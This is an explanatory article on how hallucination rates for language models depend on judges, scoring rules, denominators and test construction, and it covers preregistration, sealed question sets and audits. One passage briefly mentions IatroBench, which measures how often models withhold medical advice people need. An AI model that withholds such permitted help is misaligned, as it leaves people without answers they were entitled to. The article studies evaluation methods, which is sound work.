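A hallucination rate can change even if the questions, the wording and the answers stay the same, because many answers are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Haas and colleagues found examples while improving the judge for SimpleQA Verified. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the reference answer was 7. A model replied that the series never states the exact number, though he had clearly been there a long time. A grader could count that reply as an abstention, or as a hallucination because it denies the existence of a number that the reference answer provides. When Haas and colleagues had a model grade each answer ten times, replies like this one were among those whose grades varied most.

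### From 8.9% to 31.3% on the same answers

*The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, measured how much the treatment of such answers can affect the hallucination rate. Five models answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the test set about popular misconceptions, and another model judged the 3,950 answers. The study separated out three kinds of answer: abstentions, in which the model says it doesn't know; policy refusals, in which it declines because of its developer's rules; and ambiguous answers, on which the judge reached no clear verdict. Across three scoring regimes, or rules for counting these answers, the overall hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%.

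The judge found 22.4% of the answers ambiguous, which equals the difference between the hallucination rates under the most lenient regime (8.9%) and the strictest (31.3%). The most lenient regime therefore seems to count every ambiguous answer as free of hallucination, and the strictest seems to count every one as hallucinated. If so, both regimes treat abstentions and policy refusals the same way, and the whole 3.5-fold difference comes from ambiguous answers. Excluding those answers would give a rate of 11.5% (8.9 out of 77.6).

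The same arithmetic applies to a single model. Llama 70B's rate ranged from 9.8% to 43.8% across six conditions (three regimes, each with two judges). That 34-point range equals the share of Llama's answers that the first judge found ambiguous. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 7.2% to 27.8%.

The second judge, a Claude model, found only 13.7% of the answers ambiguous, so its lenient and strict rates should be closer together. A smaller gap doesn't show that a judge is better, because a judge that never called an answer ambiguous would have no gap even if its verdicts were no more accurate.

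The models' ranking changed five times across the six conditions, but some of these changes may be due to chance. GPT-4o and Llama are 16 points apart at the high ends of their ranges but 2.6 points apart at the low ends, which is about as much as sampling error alone could produce with 790 questions. Lenient scoring puts the models so close together that they can easily swap places.

### From 100 checked answers to an overall rate

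Three people then checked 100 of the ambiguous answers, and 77% turned out to be hallucinations. The preprint combines this with the judge's verdicts to reach what it calls a ground-truth rate of 26.1%, apparently as follows:

$$8.9\% + 0.77 \times 22.4\% \approx 26.1\%$$

The small sample is not the main weakness of this step. The Wilson interval for 77 in 100 runs from 68% to 84%, which puts the overall rate between 24% and 28%. The researchers also stratified the sample, drawing set numbers of answers from different groups. If they took equal numbers from each model, Llama's ambiguous answers (34% of its total) count for too little and Claude Sonnet's (12.5%) for too much. But even if 90% of Llama's ambiguous answers and 50% of Sonnet's were hallucinations, correct weighting would raise the overall rate by less than a percentage point.

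A bigger problem is that the human check did not cover the other 78% of the answers, so the 26.1% relies on the judge for those. The judge found no hallucination in 68.7% of all answers. If it missed hallucinations in 5% of these, the true rate is 3.4 points higher, or nearly 30%. Checking a random sample of the answers it had cleared would have estimated how often it missed one.

The preprint treats the extra ambiguity of open-weight (downloadable) models such as Llama as a bias in the evaluation. Its human check suggests, more specifically, that the lenient regime understates Llama's hallucination rate by much more than the strict regime overstates it. If 77% of each model's ambiguous answers were hallucinations, Llama's rate would be about 36% and GPT-4o's about 23%, both much closer to the strict figures than to the lenient ones.

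### What the judge looks for

A judge can also reach a clear verdict by checking the wrong thing. Suppose the pharmacist's reference answer for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is "4 g", and the chatbot says "4 g, with at least four hours between doses". The addition is true, but the reference answer doesn't contain it. A judge that checks for support in the reference will call the answer hallucinated, while one that checks for false statements will not.

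Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters. They collected answers from three small models to 300 questions, about a third of them from TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person relabeled 300 of them with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Seven models then judged the same answers under different instructions. The table gives the hallucination rates for three of the judges, calculated from the published error counts.

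| Judge | Looks for | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Falsehoods | 45% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | Support in the reference | 81% | 79% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | Falsehoods | 47% | 38% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support in the reference | 48% | 45% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Falsehoods | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | Support in the reference | 52% | 59% | 58% |
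| Llama-3-8B | Falsehoods | 21% | 22% | 13% |

Mistral's hallucination rate on the same 300 answers ranges from 13% to 99%, depending on how they are judged. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the instruction about support literally, rejecting nearly every answer that said more than the reference did. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same instruction, stayed close to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that using a capable judge is not enough, because capable judges can apply the same instruction differently.

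They also tested whether true additions to the answers caused the false alarms. When they removed the additional material, the false alarm rate under the first instruction fell from 53% to 23%. Rewriting that instruction in more detail, without changing what the judge had to look for, made no detectable difference.

Under both instructions, GPT-5.4 ranked the three models in the same order as the human did, but Llama-3-8B did not. When told to look for falsehoods, Llama-3-8B missed most of them and gave the lowest hallucination rate to Mistral, which had the highest according to the human labels. A test builder can discover such a failure by labeling a few dozen answers by hand before using a judge model for the rest.

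### Relabeling by people

Error rates based on human labels also depend on the counting rule. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. At least two people read each of 1,741 passages that contained a factual claim. They disagreed about 402 passages and agreed that only 6 contained an error. The share of passages that count as containing an error is therefore 23% if one reader's objection is enough, but 0.3% if all readers must object.

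Cecil and Freedman suspected that readers were overlooking errors, so they had GPT-5 search for more. They then sent 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed, to two further groups, medical experts and professional fact-checkers. The experts found an error in about 84% of the passages and the fact-checkers in about 75%, so many of the original readers had missed errors. But the number of errors found in a second round of labeling depends on who does it. The two groups agreed on only 73% of the passages, and when two fact-checkers judged the same passage, they agreed 67% of the time.

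*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reports a similar effect on two older collections of labeled news summaries. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the summaries again, and two people settled cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. In the first collection, QAGS-C, relabeling raised the share of hallucinated summaries from 51.9% to 56.2%. The net change was 10 labels out of 235, but the published breakdown shows that 22 labels (9%) changed, 16 from sound to hallucinated and 6 the other way.

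In the second collection, SummEval, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.5%. This understates the effect, because the two people judged only the first 100 of the 242 disputed summaries. The increase exactly matches the changes among those 100. If the other 142 changed in the same proportions, the share would be about 23.5%.

Both adjudicators belonged to the research team, and they saw the models' verdicts and reasons before deciding. When they still disagreed after discussion, the two models' verdicts also counted as votes. The adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of the SummEval cases in which both models contradicted the original label. The models' reasons may have persuaded them in some of those cases. The researchers could have tested this by showing the same summaries to other people without the models' reasons.

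### Two models and three denominators

Even after every label is settled, researchers must still choose the denominator. The SimpleQA Verified results for two models show how much this choice can matter.

| Share of answers that were wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Of attempted questions | 44% | 46% |
| Of all questions | 44% | 16% |
| Of questions not answered correctly | 98% | 20% |

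The models are nearly tied in the first row, but in the last row Gemini's rate is almost five times Claude's, because Claude abstained on most questions and Gemini on hardly any.

The first row matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have already received. The models differ little on this measure, and Claude's caution on other questions doesn't help that person. The second row suits an organization deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public, because it gives the number of false answers to expect per hundred questions. The third row is most useful to a developer who wants the model to hand over to a search engine or a person when it doesn't know something. Claude did so four times out of five, and Gemini almost never did.

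None of the rows takes into account how many questions a model answers correctly, and here Gemini was far ahead, with about 55% to Claude's 19%. One way to combine the two is to give a point for each correct answer and subtract *λ* points for each wrong one, where *λ* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Per 100 questions, the scores are

$$\text{Gemini: } 55.3 - 43.7\lambda \qquad \text{Claude: } 19.2 - 16.3\lambda$$

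Claude scores higher only if *λ* is above about 1.3. At those values both scores are negative, so a user who can't check the answers would do better to ask neither model. This applies only to these deliberately difficult questions.

### AA-Omniscience and the guessing rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third denominator for the figure it publishes as the hallucination rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test as 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model gets no search tool, and the prompt says that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model then sorts the answers into *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstained, and the hallucination rate is

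$$\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is in effect a guessing rate, and partially correct answers lower it just as abstentions do. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" gets partial credit, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by giving less precise answers.

In the first results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of 26%, but the answers they gave were about equally reliable. GPT-5 was correct on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 49%, while Haiku was correct on 16% and wrong on about 22%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's attempts were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's.

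A model can also do well on this measure by knowing nothing and admitting it. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones (the *λ* = 1 case of the formula above). But Jackson and colleagues point out that even on this score, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 models tested at launch.

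The trade-off between knowledge and caution is less stark in the best models of late 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Anthropic's model now gets more answers right and Google's guesses much less, the reverse of how Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared.

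### Removing questions that models answer correctly

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has fewer questions (3,000), partly because it removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to tell models apart. The denominator determines whether removing them affects the hallucination rate.

Suppose a model answers *c* of *N* questions correctly and *i* incorrectly, and the builder removes *k* questions that it answered correctly. Its error rate over all questions rises from *i*/*N* to *i*/(*N* − *k*). Its rate among answers that were not correct becomes

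$$\frac{i}{(N-k)-(c-k)} = \frac{i}{N-c}$$

which is what it was before. The removed questions were never in that denominator. The pharmacist's trial shows the effect of dropping 20 of the 60 correctly answered questions.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 25% | 31% |
| Attempted answers | 29% | 38% |
| Answers that were not correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |

This protection is complete only for a model that got all the removed questions right. Removing questions that a weaker model got wrong lowers its rate, and removing questions on which it abstained raises the rate.

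The published results for both versions include Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting, so its scores can serve as a check. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 68% |
| Net score | 43 | 46 |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 24% | about 22% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | about 73% | about 69% |

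The third row fell, but it would have risen if Artificial Analysis had done nothing except remove questions that Fable answered correctly. Removing 3,000 such questions would have lowered Fable's accuracy to 34% and doubled its share of wrong answers to 48%. The fourth row is roughly stable, as predicted, and may not have changed at all, since the published scores are rounded to whole numbers.

This is because removal was only one of several changes. Artificial Analysis also took out the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Corrections probably help a strong model most, because faulty questions make up a larger share of its apparent failures. The grading model also changed. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, while version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores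 rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider set of tests in August.

Most other models got lower net scores on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of saturated questions, not to a decline in the models. This explanation fits the scoring method, since removing correct answers lowers the net score too. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. It could measure the effect of the removal alone by rescoring each model's version 1 answers without the saturated questions, which would require no new answers or grading.

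## Preregistering a test for a model not yet released

Artificial Analysis changed its questions and its grader after seeing how models did on the first version of its test. Test builders can rule out such choices by preregistering the questions, the scoring rule and the denominator. Preregistration has a mixed record in psychology. It has another weakness in hallucination testing, because anyone can privately try the questions on an existing chatbot, revise them and then file the plan.

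The plan's time stamp shows when the researcher filed it, but not what they had already seen. Suppose the pharmacist privately tries 20 sets of 100 questions on a chatbot with a true hallucination rate of 20%, then registers the set with the highest rate. That highest rate will average about 27.5%. If the chatbot gives the same answers every time, the registered run will reproduce it exactly. The pharmacist will have followed the public plan, but the reported rate will be about 7.5 points too high on average.

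In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary because they make hidden searching easier. Vaccaro was replying to Horton and colleagues, who had argued that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates toward it. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

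In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for refusals and the instructions to any judge model. They also state how many prompts they tried beforehand and on which models. This helps readers when the researchers are honest, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest ones can lie. The team behind the registered legal queries disclosed that it had run one query early, and readers had to trust that it had not run the others.

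Even a fully disclosed plan can select for cases where models fail. Gringras (2026) registered 60 medical scenarios for *IatroBench*, which measures how often models withhold advice that people need, not how often they hallucinate. Gringras had first run pilots on existing models, and required every scenario except the six controls to have triggered models' safety habits in at least four of them. The plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis, yet 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. Gringras lists this and other departures from the plan in a table, and warns that the results apply only to scenarios of this kind.

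### Searching 18 models for a result

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily a researcher can get a desired result by choosing among models and prompts. They studied social science, where researchers increasingly have models label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. The team repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on both the models' labels and reference labels, which were mostly made by humans. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

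When the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed one in 94.4% of cases. When the labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These figures come from searching at least 90 combinations. With 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, but these tests used the same texts and so were not independent.

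The risk is also high for someone who picks one reasonable combination and doesn't search. Baumann and colleagues put the chance of a wrong conclusion at about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. They count a conclusion as wrong when the two sets of labels lead to different verdicts. A few labels can change a borderline result, so some of these errors are less serious than they sound.

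A hallucination test that uses a model as judge has the same problem, since the judge's labels determine the hallucination rate. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination in advance and reporting them all. They found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

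### The next-model protocol

In June 2026, three researchers proposed a way around private trials, which is to register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. The protocol has four steps:

1. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, trying as many prompts, settings and scoring rules as they like.
2. They file a public plan that fixes the procedure and the analysis, and defines which future models qualify.
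3. They wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. They run the procedure on that model and report the result, whatever it is.

The definition in step 2 has to be strict, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient model. The protocol included general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It excluded small and specialized versions. If several models came out together, the one OpenRouter listed first would count. Under rules also set in advance, researchers would retry once after an unusable answer, drop the answer if the retry failed, and exclude a model if more than half of its answers were unusable.

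The designers tested the protocol on two tasks with known true values. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the designers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in half of the pairs.

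The designers imagined a researcher who hopes to find AI-written reviews or falling calorie intake. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They ran both tasks on 20 models in 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. Then they checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released.

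| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Failed in the registered run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The last row comes from the designers' own use of the protocol. They registered their plan in March 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.20 was the first qualifying model released afterward. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok.

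Even when the imaginary researcher tried to beat the protocol by registering whichever configuration gave the highest result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of hacks failed. When only one company's models qualified, at least half of hacks failed, though some of these groups were very small.

### How much of this is chance

The 53% threshold is very close to the true value of 50%. If a model simply guessed on each of the 100 pairs, the chance that it would pick the later day at least 53 times is

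$$P(X \geq 53) = \sum_{k=53}^{100} \binom{100}{k} 0.5^{100} \approx 31\%$$

If every hack in the diary task were independent noise, about 69% would fail on the next model. The observed failure rate is 73%, and its interval easily includes 69%. Under the same assumption, there is about a 40% chance that at least five of the six hacks would fail in the registered run.

Of 184 usable published results in the diary task, 44 (24%) reached 53%. In 12 of those 44 cases (27%), the same configuration also reached 53% on the next model. Success on one model was therefore almost no help in predicting success on the next, as one would expect if most of the successes were luck.

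A stricter threshold would raise the failure rate without giving better evidence that the protocol stops real prompt effects. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59 of 100, and only 2 of the 44 hacks reached 59%. But an effect that was only noise would also fail to recur about 96% of the time at that threshold.

The protocol is still useful against noise. A researcher with 11 independent tries at the diary task would find at least one hack by luck 98% of the time. Committing to one configuration and running it once on a new model reduces this to 31%. But any fresh run with independent noise would do the same, including a run of the old model on new diary pairs. The diary results don't show that a real effect of a prompt disappears when a new model comes out.

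The results hint that some effects persist. Hacks from two configurations, one that included worked examples and one that restricted the randomness of the answers, recurred in 10 of 15 cases, while hacks from the other nine configurations recurred in 2 of 29. But singling out two configurations after seeing the results is itself a forking path, so someone would need to test this pattern on new data.

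### A prompt that worked on one company's models

The peer-review results look less like noise. Only 12% of all usable results reached the 3% threshold, but configurations that reached it on one model did so again on the next model 26% of the time.

One prompt described AI detection as promising and gave the model rules for handling unclear evidence. It produced a hack on all five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and on none of the other 14 models with usable results. The effect looks real and specific to OpenAI's models of that period. By the designers' count, it still failed four times out of five, because the next model released was usually a rival's. If only OpenAI's models had counted as the next model, it would have succeeded four times out of five.

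If the claim is about language models in general, the test should fail here, because the effect wasn't general. But a researcher who registers a plan for one company's models gets much less protection against quirks that those models share. A single new model is also a small sample of future models, so a researcher who wants to make a general claim would do better to register a test on the next five models released, with at least one from each major company.

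### Real effects and the wait

The designers also checked whether they could still detect real effects with the safeguard in place. They resampled the diary pairs so that the later day was lower in 55% of them, then 60%, and so on up to 95%. After detecting the effect with one model, they tried to detect it again, either with the next model or with the same model on resampled pairs. The detection rates were similar, and their confidence intervals overlapped at every effect strength.

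This is reassuring, but the lenient threshold makes small effects easy to detect. If the true share is 55% and answers vary by chance as before, the result would meet a 53% threshold about 69% of the time and a 59% threshold about 24% of the time.

Someone who registered a test on a random day between August 7, 2025 and May 27, 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5 days, for the next qualifying model.

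Waiting without registering would not be enough, because the researcher could still search the new model. Four of the six models that came out after the designers' registration allowed at least one hack. A researcher could also file many plans and mention only the one that worked. Registries offer some protection against this: AsPredicted flags near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Neither changes the incentive to search for a striking result, a broader limitation that Maziarz (2026) discusses in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*

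### What a hallucination tester could register

A hallucination rate is a property of the model, whereas the truth in both tasks was in the data and stayed the same whichever model read it. If a chatbot hallucinates on 20% of the pharmacist's questions and its successor on 12%, the new run can't show whether the first figure was too high or the successor is better.

The protocol therefore suits claims that are meant to hold across models. Good candidates include Giskard's finding that requests for brevity make many models worse at rejecting falsehoods, or a claim that some remedy halves the hallucination rate. The pharmacist could predict that adding "Say so if you are not sure" will lower the share of false answers by at least five percentage points. The plan would contain every question in both wordings, the reference answers, the judge's instructions and the denominator. If the prediction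 held for the next several models, readers could be fairly confident that it didn't come from private searching.

The pharmacist originally wanted to know how often the chatbot that patients currently use tells them something false. The protocol can't measure this because it tests an unreleased chatbot instead.

A new model also does nothing to make a hard test set easier. Recall the eight independent test sets whose true difficulty typically varied by 5 points either way and whose sampling error was 4 points. For a chatbot with a true rate of 20%, the highest of the eight rates averaged 29%. The share of that excess that reflects real differences between the sets is, on average,

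$$\frac{5^2}{4^2 + 5^2} \approx 61\%$$

If the next chatbot also has a true hallucination rate of 20% and the same sets are hard for it, its expected rate on the chosen set is at least 25.5%. The expected rate will be higher if the chosen set also contains unusually hard questions by chance, because the registered run will include the same questions. A test set built from questions that a screening model got wrong has the same problem.

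Builders can at least register how they will adjust the difficulty. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans with rules such as switching to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Readers then know what result led to the harder questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, goes further and includes a question about whether the developers registered the design, including the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before building the test.

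Naming a judge model in the plan may not fix its behavior. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, registered a requirement that a judge's responses to identical requests on consecutive days agree at 0.99 or higher. Agreement was 0.78, which ended that stage of the project. Agreement within a day was about as low (0.805), so the day's wait was not the cause. The task was unusually demanding because the judge had to put ten candidates, many of them nearly tied, in exactly the same order each time. A yes-or-no label for a hallucination should be more stable, but the pharmacist would need to measure this before registering a threshold. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have exposed the problem.

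### Sealed questions for an existing model

The pharmacist can measure a current chatbot's hallucination rate by keeping the questions secret instead of waiting for a new model. They would specify the source frame, the number of questions of each type and the definition of a hallucination. A second team would then write the questions and reference answers without trying them on the chatbot, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Meanwhile, the pharmacist could tune the prompt and the judge on practice questions. After registering the plan, they would open the file and run the test once.

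The pharmacist could still query the chatbot in private, but couldn't use its answers to choose among the sealed questions. This gives the same protection against selected noise as the next-model protocol and still measures the target quantity. However, it requires trusting the second team, which could run its own trials before sealing the file. The questions stop being secret once the pharmacist sends them to the chatbot's developer, so a later test needs new ones.

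Researchers have recently used simpler versions of this, in which they reserve part of their data:

- *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) kept its test items sealed until its authors had fixed the plan, which they registered on November 3, 2026. The plan counts every item in the denominator, whatever the model answers.
- *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), on arithmetic sign errors, locked the test items and pass marks for each model before measuring it. Its authors tested the models in sequence and used lessons from the earlier ones to set the later pass marks.
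- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), on how well models describe themselves, fixed its claims in writing and then scored the reserved data exactly once. Some claims held up as specified. The evidence for another, that larger models are no better at this, was weaker than planned, because the interval was too wide to rule out an improvement.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also tested existing models. Its authors locked the prompts, predictions and scoring scripts before collecting the main data, and their software stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the planned one. Locking prevents later changes to the criteria, but without sealed items it can't rule out private trials beforehand.

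Sealing the questions doesn't remove the second team's preferences, such as a liking for obscure drugs. The pharmacist can limit the effect of these preferences with a detailed specification, or ask three teams to write 100 questions each. If the three hallucination rates differed by much more than sampling error, the pharmacist would know that the specification had left too many choices to the teams, and could report the range along with the average.

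## An audit for the construction of a hallucination test set

Sealing the questions stops a researcher from choosing them by their results. But readers still can't see which drafts the researcher threw out, or how much another wording or judge would have changed the hallucination rate. An audit could record these choices and measure the effect of the largest ones. Nobody has tested the audit proposed below as a whole, and the evidence for its separate steps ranges from good to thin.

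Before running any question on a chatbot, the team should:

1. State the target quantity.
2. Write a specification that fixes the source frame, the rules for wording and dropping questions, the judge and the denominator.
3. File both with a public time stamp.

While writing the questions, it should:

4. Log every drafted question and the reason for each removal, and decide on removals without seeing any model's answers.

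Afterwards, it should:

5. Have a second team write a parallel set from the same specification.
6. Run several wordings of the questions.
7. Check the judge against people.
8. Run a baseline that cannot know the answers.
9. Publish a multiverse table, the number of versions tried and a log of later changes.

### The specification

The pharmacist might define the target quantity as the share of patients' questions about their medicines to which a named version of a chatbot, on its default settings, gives an answer containing something false that the patient could act on. This definition settles several later choices. The source frame should be a record of questions from the pharmacy counter rather than package leaflets. Abstentions stay in the denominator because it includes every question patients ask, even those the chatbot doesn't answer.

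Someone who knows the subject should help write the questions as well as the reference answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, say they learned this "the hard way" from 64 questions about voting and medicine. A political consultant helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical questions themselves and asked a physician only for the answers. They then scored the experts' answers and GPT-3.5's with a set of automatic measures. On the combined hallucination score, where lower is better, the consultant got 9.2 and GPT-3.5 got 11.0, but the physician did considerably worse than GPT-3.5.

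The physician's score was high mainly because the answers were dense with factual claims, not because the physician was hallucinating. The answers also named several possible diagnoses and cited no sources, as doctors' answers to patients usually do. When the researchers asked what the physician would cite if forced to, the physician named medical school.

This is weak evidence that involving the physician late caused the problem. Each subject had only one expert, voting rules have clearer answers than diagnoses do, and the scoring measures may have contributed more to the problem than the questions did. But it suggests scoring the reference answers as if a chatbot had written them, which takes little effort. If the judge finds hallucinations in the pharmacist's answers, the judge or the scoring rule needs fixing before the main run.

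Experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues reply that every team can reuse the same expert questions for each new generation of models. That requires publishing the questions, and models may then be trained on them. One compromise is to publish the specification, the log and a random half of the questions, and keep the other half private, much as the legal study's team did with its data. If a later model does much better on the published half, it was probably trained on those questions. With 50 questions in each half, though, the gap would have to be about 16 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

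A more basic objection is that nobody can write good rules before seeing how chatbots answer. Under *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for registering and reporting AI evaluations, the plan is "not carved in stone", and teams can return to an earlier stage as long as they document the deviation. The pharmacist can explore freely on 30 practice questions, then discard them and register the plan.

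The plan has to be time-stamped before the first run, not just before publication. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that its plan was time-stamped before its preprint, which is a weaker assurance. It also lists its deviations from the plan, which is good practice.

### Twenty dropped questions

Suppose the pharmacist drafts 120 questions, drops 20 and runs the other 100. The chatbot hallucinates on 22, so the rate is 22%. Nobody knows how it would have done on the 20 dropped questions, but it can't have hallucinated on fewer than none of them or more than all of them. If *h* is the number of hallucinations, *k* the number of questions kept and *d* the number dropped, the rate *r* for all the drafted questions lies between two limits:

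$$\frac{h}{k+d} \le r \le \frac{h+d}{k+d}$$

Here the limits are 22 in 120, or 18%, and 42 in 120, or 35%.

The gap between the limits is *d*/(*k* + *d*), or about 17 points, slightly wider than the 95% Wilson interval for 22 in 100 (15% to 31%). If the pharmacist keeps dropping a sixth of the drafts, writing more questions would narrow the interval but not the gap. Google's team dropped 77% of the questions in SimpleQA, so the limits there would be 77 points apart, too far apart to be of much use. In such cases readers need scores for the dropped questions, or scores after each step, as Google published for Gemini.

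A log narrows the limits because it shows which of the dropped questions belonged in the test at all.

| Reason for dropping | Questions | Part of the target quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the same question twice | 7 | No |
| Not about a medicine | 4 | No |
| Ambiguous | 5 | Yes |
| Reliable sources disagree on the answer | 4 | Yes |

Only nine of the dropped questions matter, so the limits become 22 in 109 and 31 in 109, or 20% and 28%. The pharmacist can narrow them further by rewriting the five ambiguous questions so that each has one answer, and running them. If the chatbot hallucinates on two of the five, only four results remain unknown and the limits are 22% and 26%.

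The reasons are useful only if the pharmacist settles them before seeing the chatbot's answers. Otherwise, the pharmacist may label a question "ambiguous" only because the chatbot's wrong answer prompted a second look.

Readers need the rule for selecting questions as well as the final test set, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They built TRIVIA+, a collection of model answers for testing hallucination detectors. To find more hallucinations with limited labeling time, they kept only questions on which one commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated. Because the paper describes the filter, readers can tell that 35% isn't the rate in everyday use.

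A log is also easy to fake. The pharmacist could run all 120 questions in private, drop the inconvenient ones and invent the reasons afterwards. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the log each day makes the log harder to rewrite later, but it doesn't reveal private trials. The parallel set is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the pharmacist's honesty. If the pharmacist secretly favored questions that the chatbot gets wrong, a second team working from the same specification should find a lower hallucination rate.

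### Faulty questions that come to light later

Some bad questions will survive the drafting stage. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for them statistically. They start from the assumption that a test measures a single ability, in which case models that do well on the rest of the test should also do better on any given question. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models get right, the reference answer may be wrong. For each of nine benchmarks, they flagged 50 questions this way and had people check them. On the best of the nine, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. (Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents the 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but in the paper it is the maximum.)

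Fixing the grader can sometimes save a question that would otherwise be dropped. Truong and colleagues also reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and found about 30 invalid. In roughly 28 of these, the question and answer were fine, but the automatic grader was at fault, for example when it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Those questions could have been kept by fixing the grader.

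The method suits large public benchmarks better than a pharmacist's 100 questions. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, which would mean labeling 6,000 to 8,000 answers. Their assumption is also doubtful for hallucination tests, which measure caution as well as knowledge. A weak but cautious model may do best on questions about drugs that don't exist, and the statistics would then flag good questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a test of several abilities can produce such patterns.

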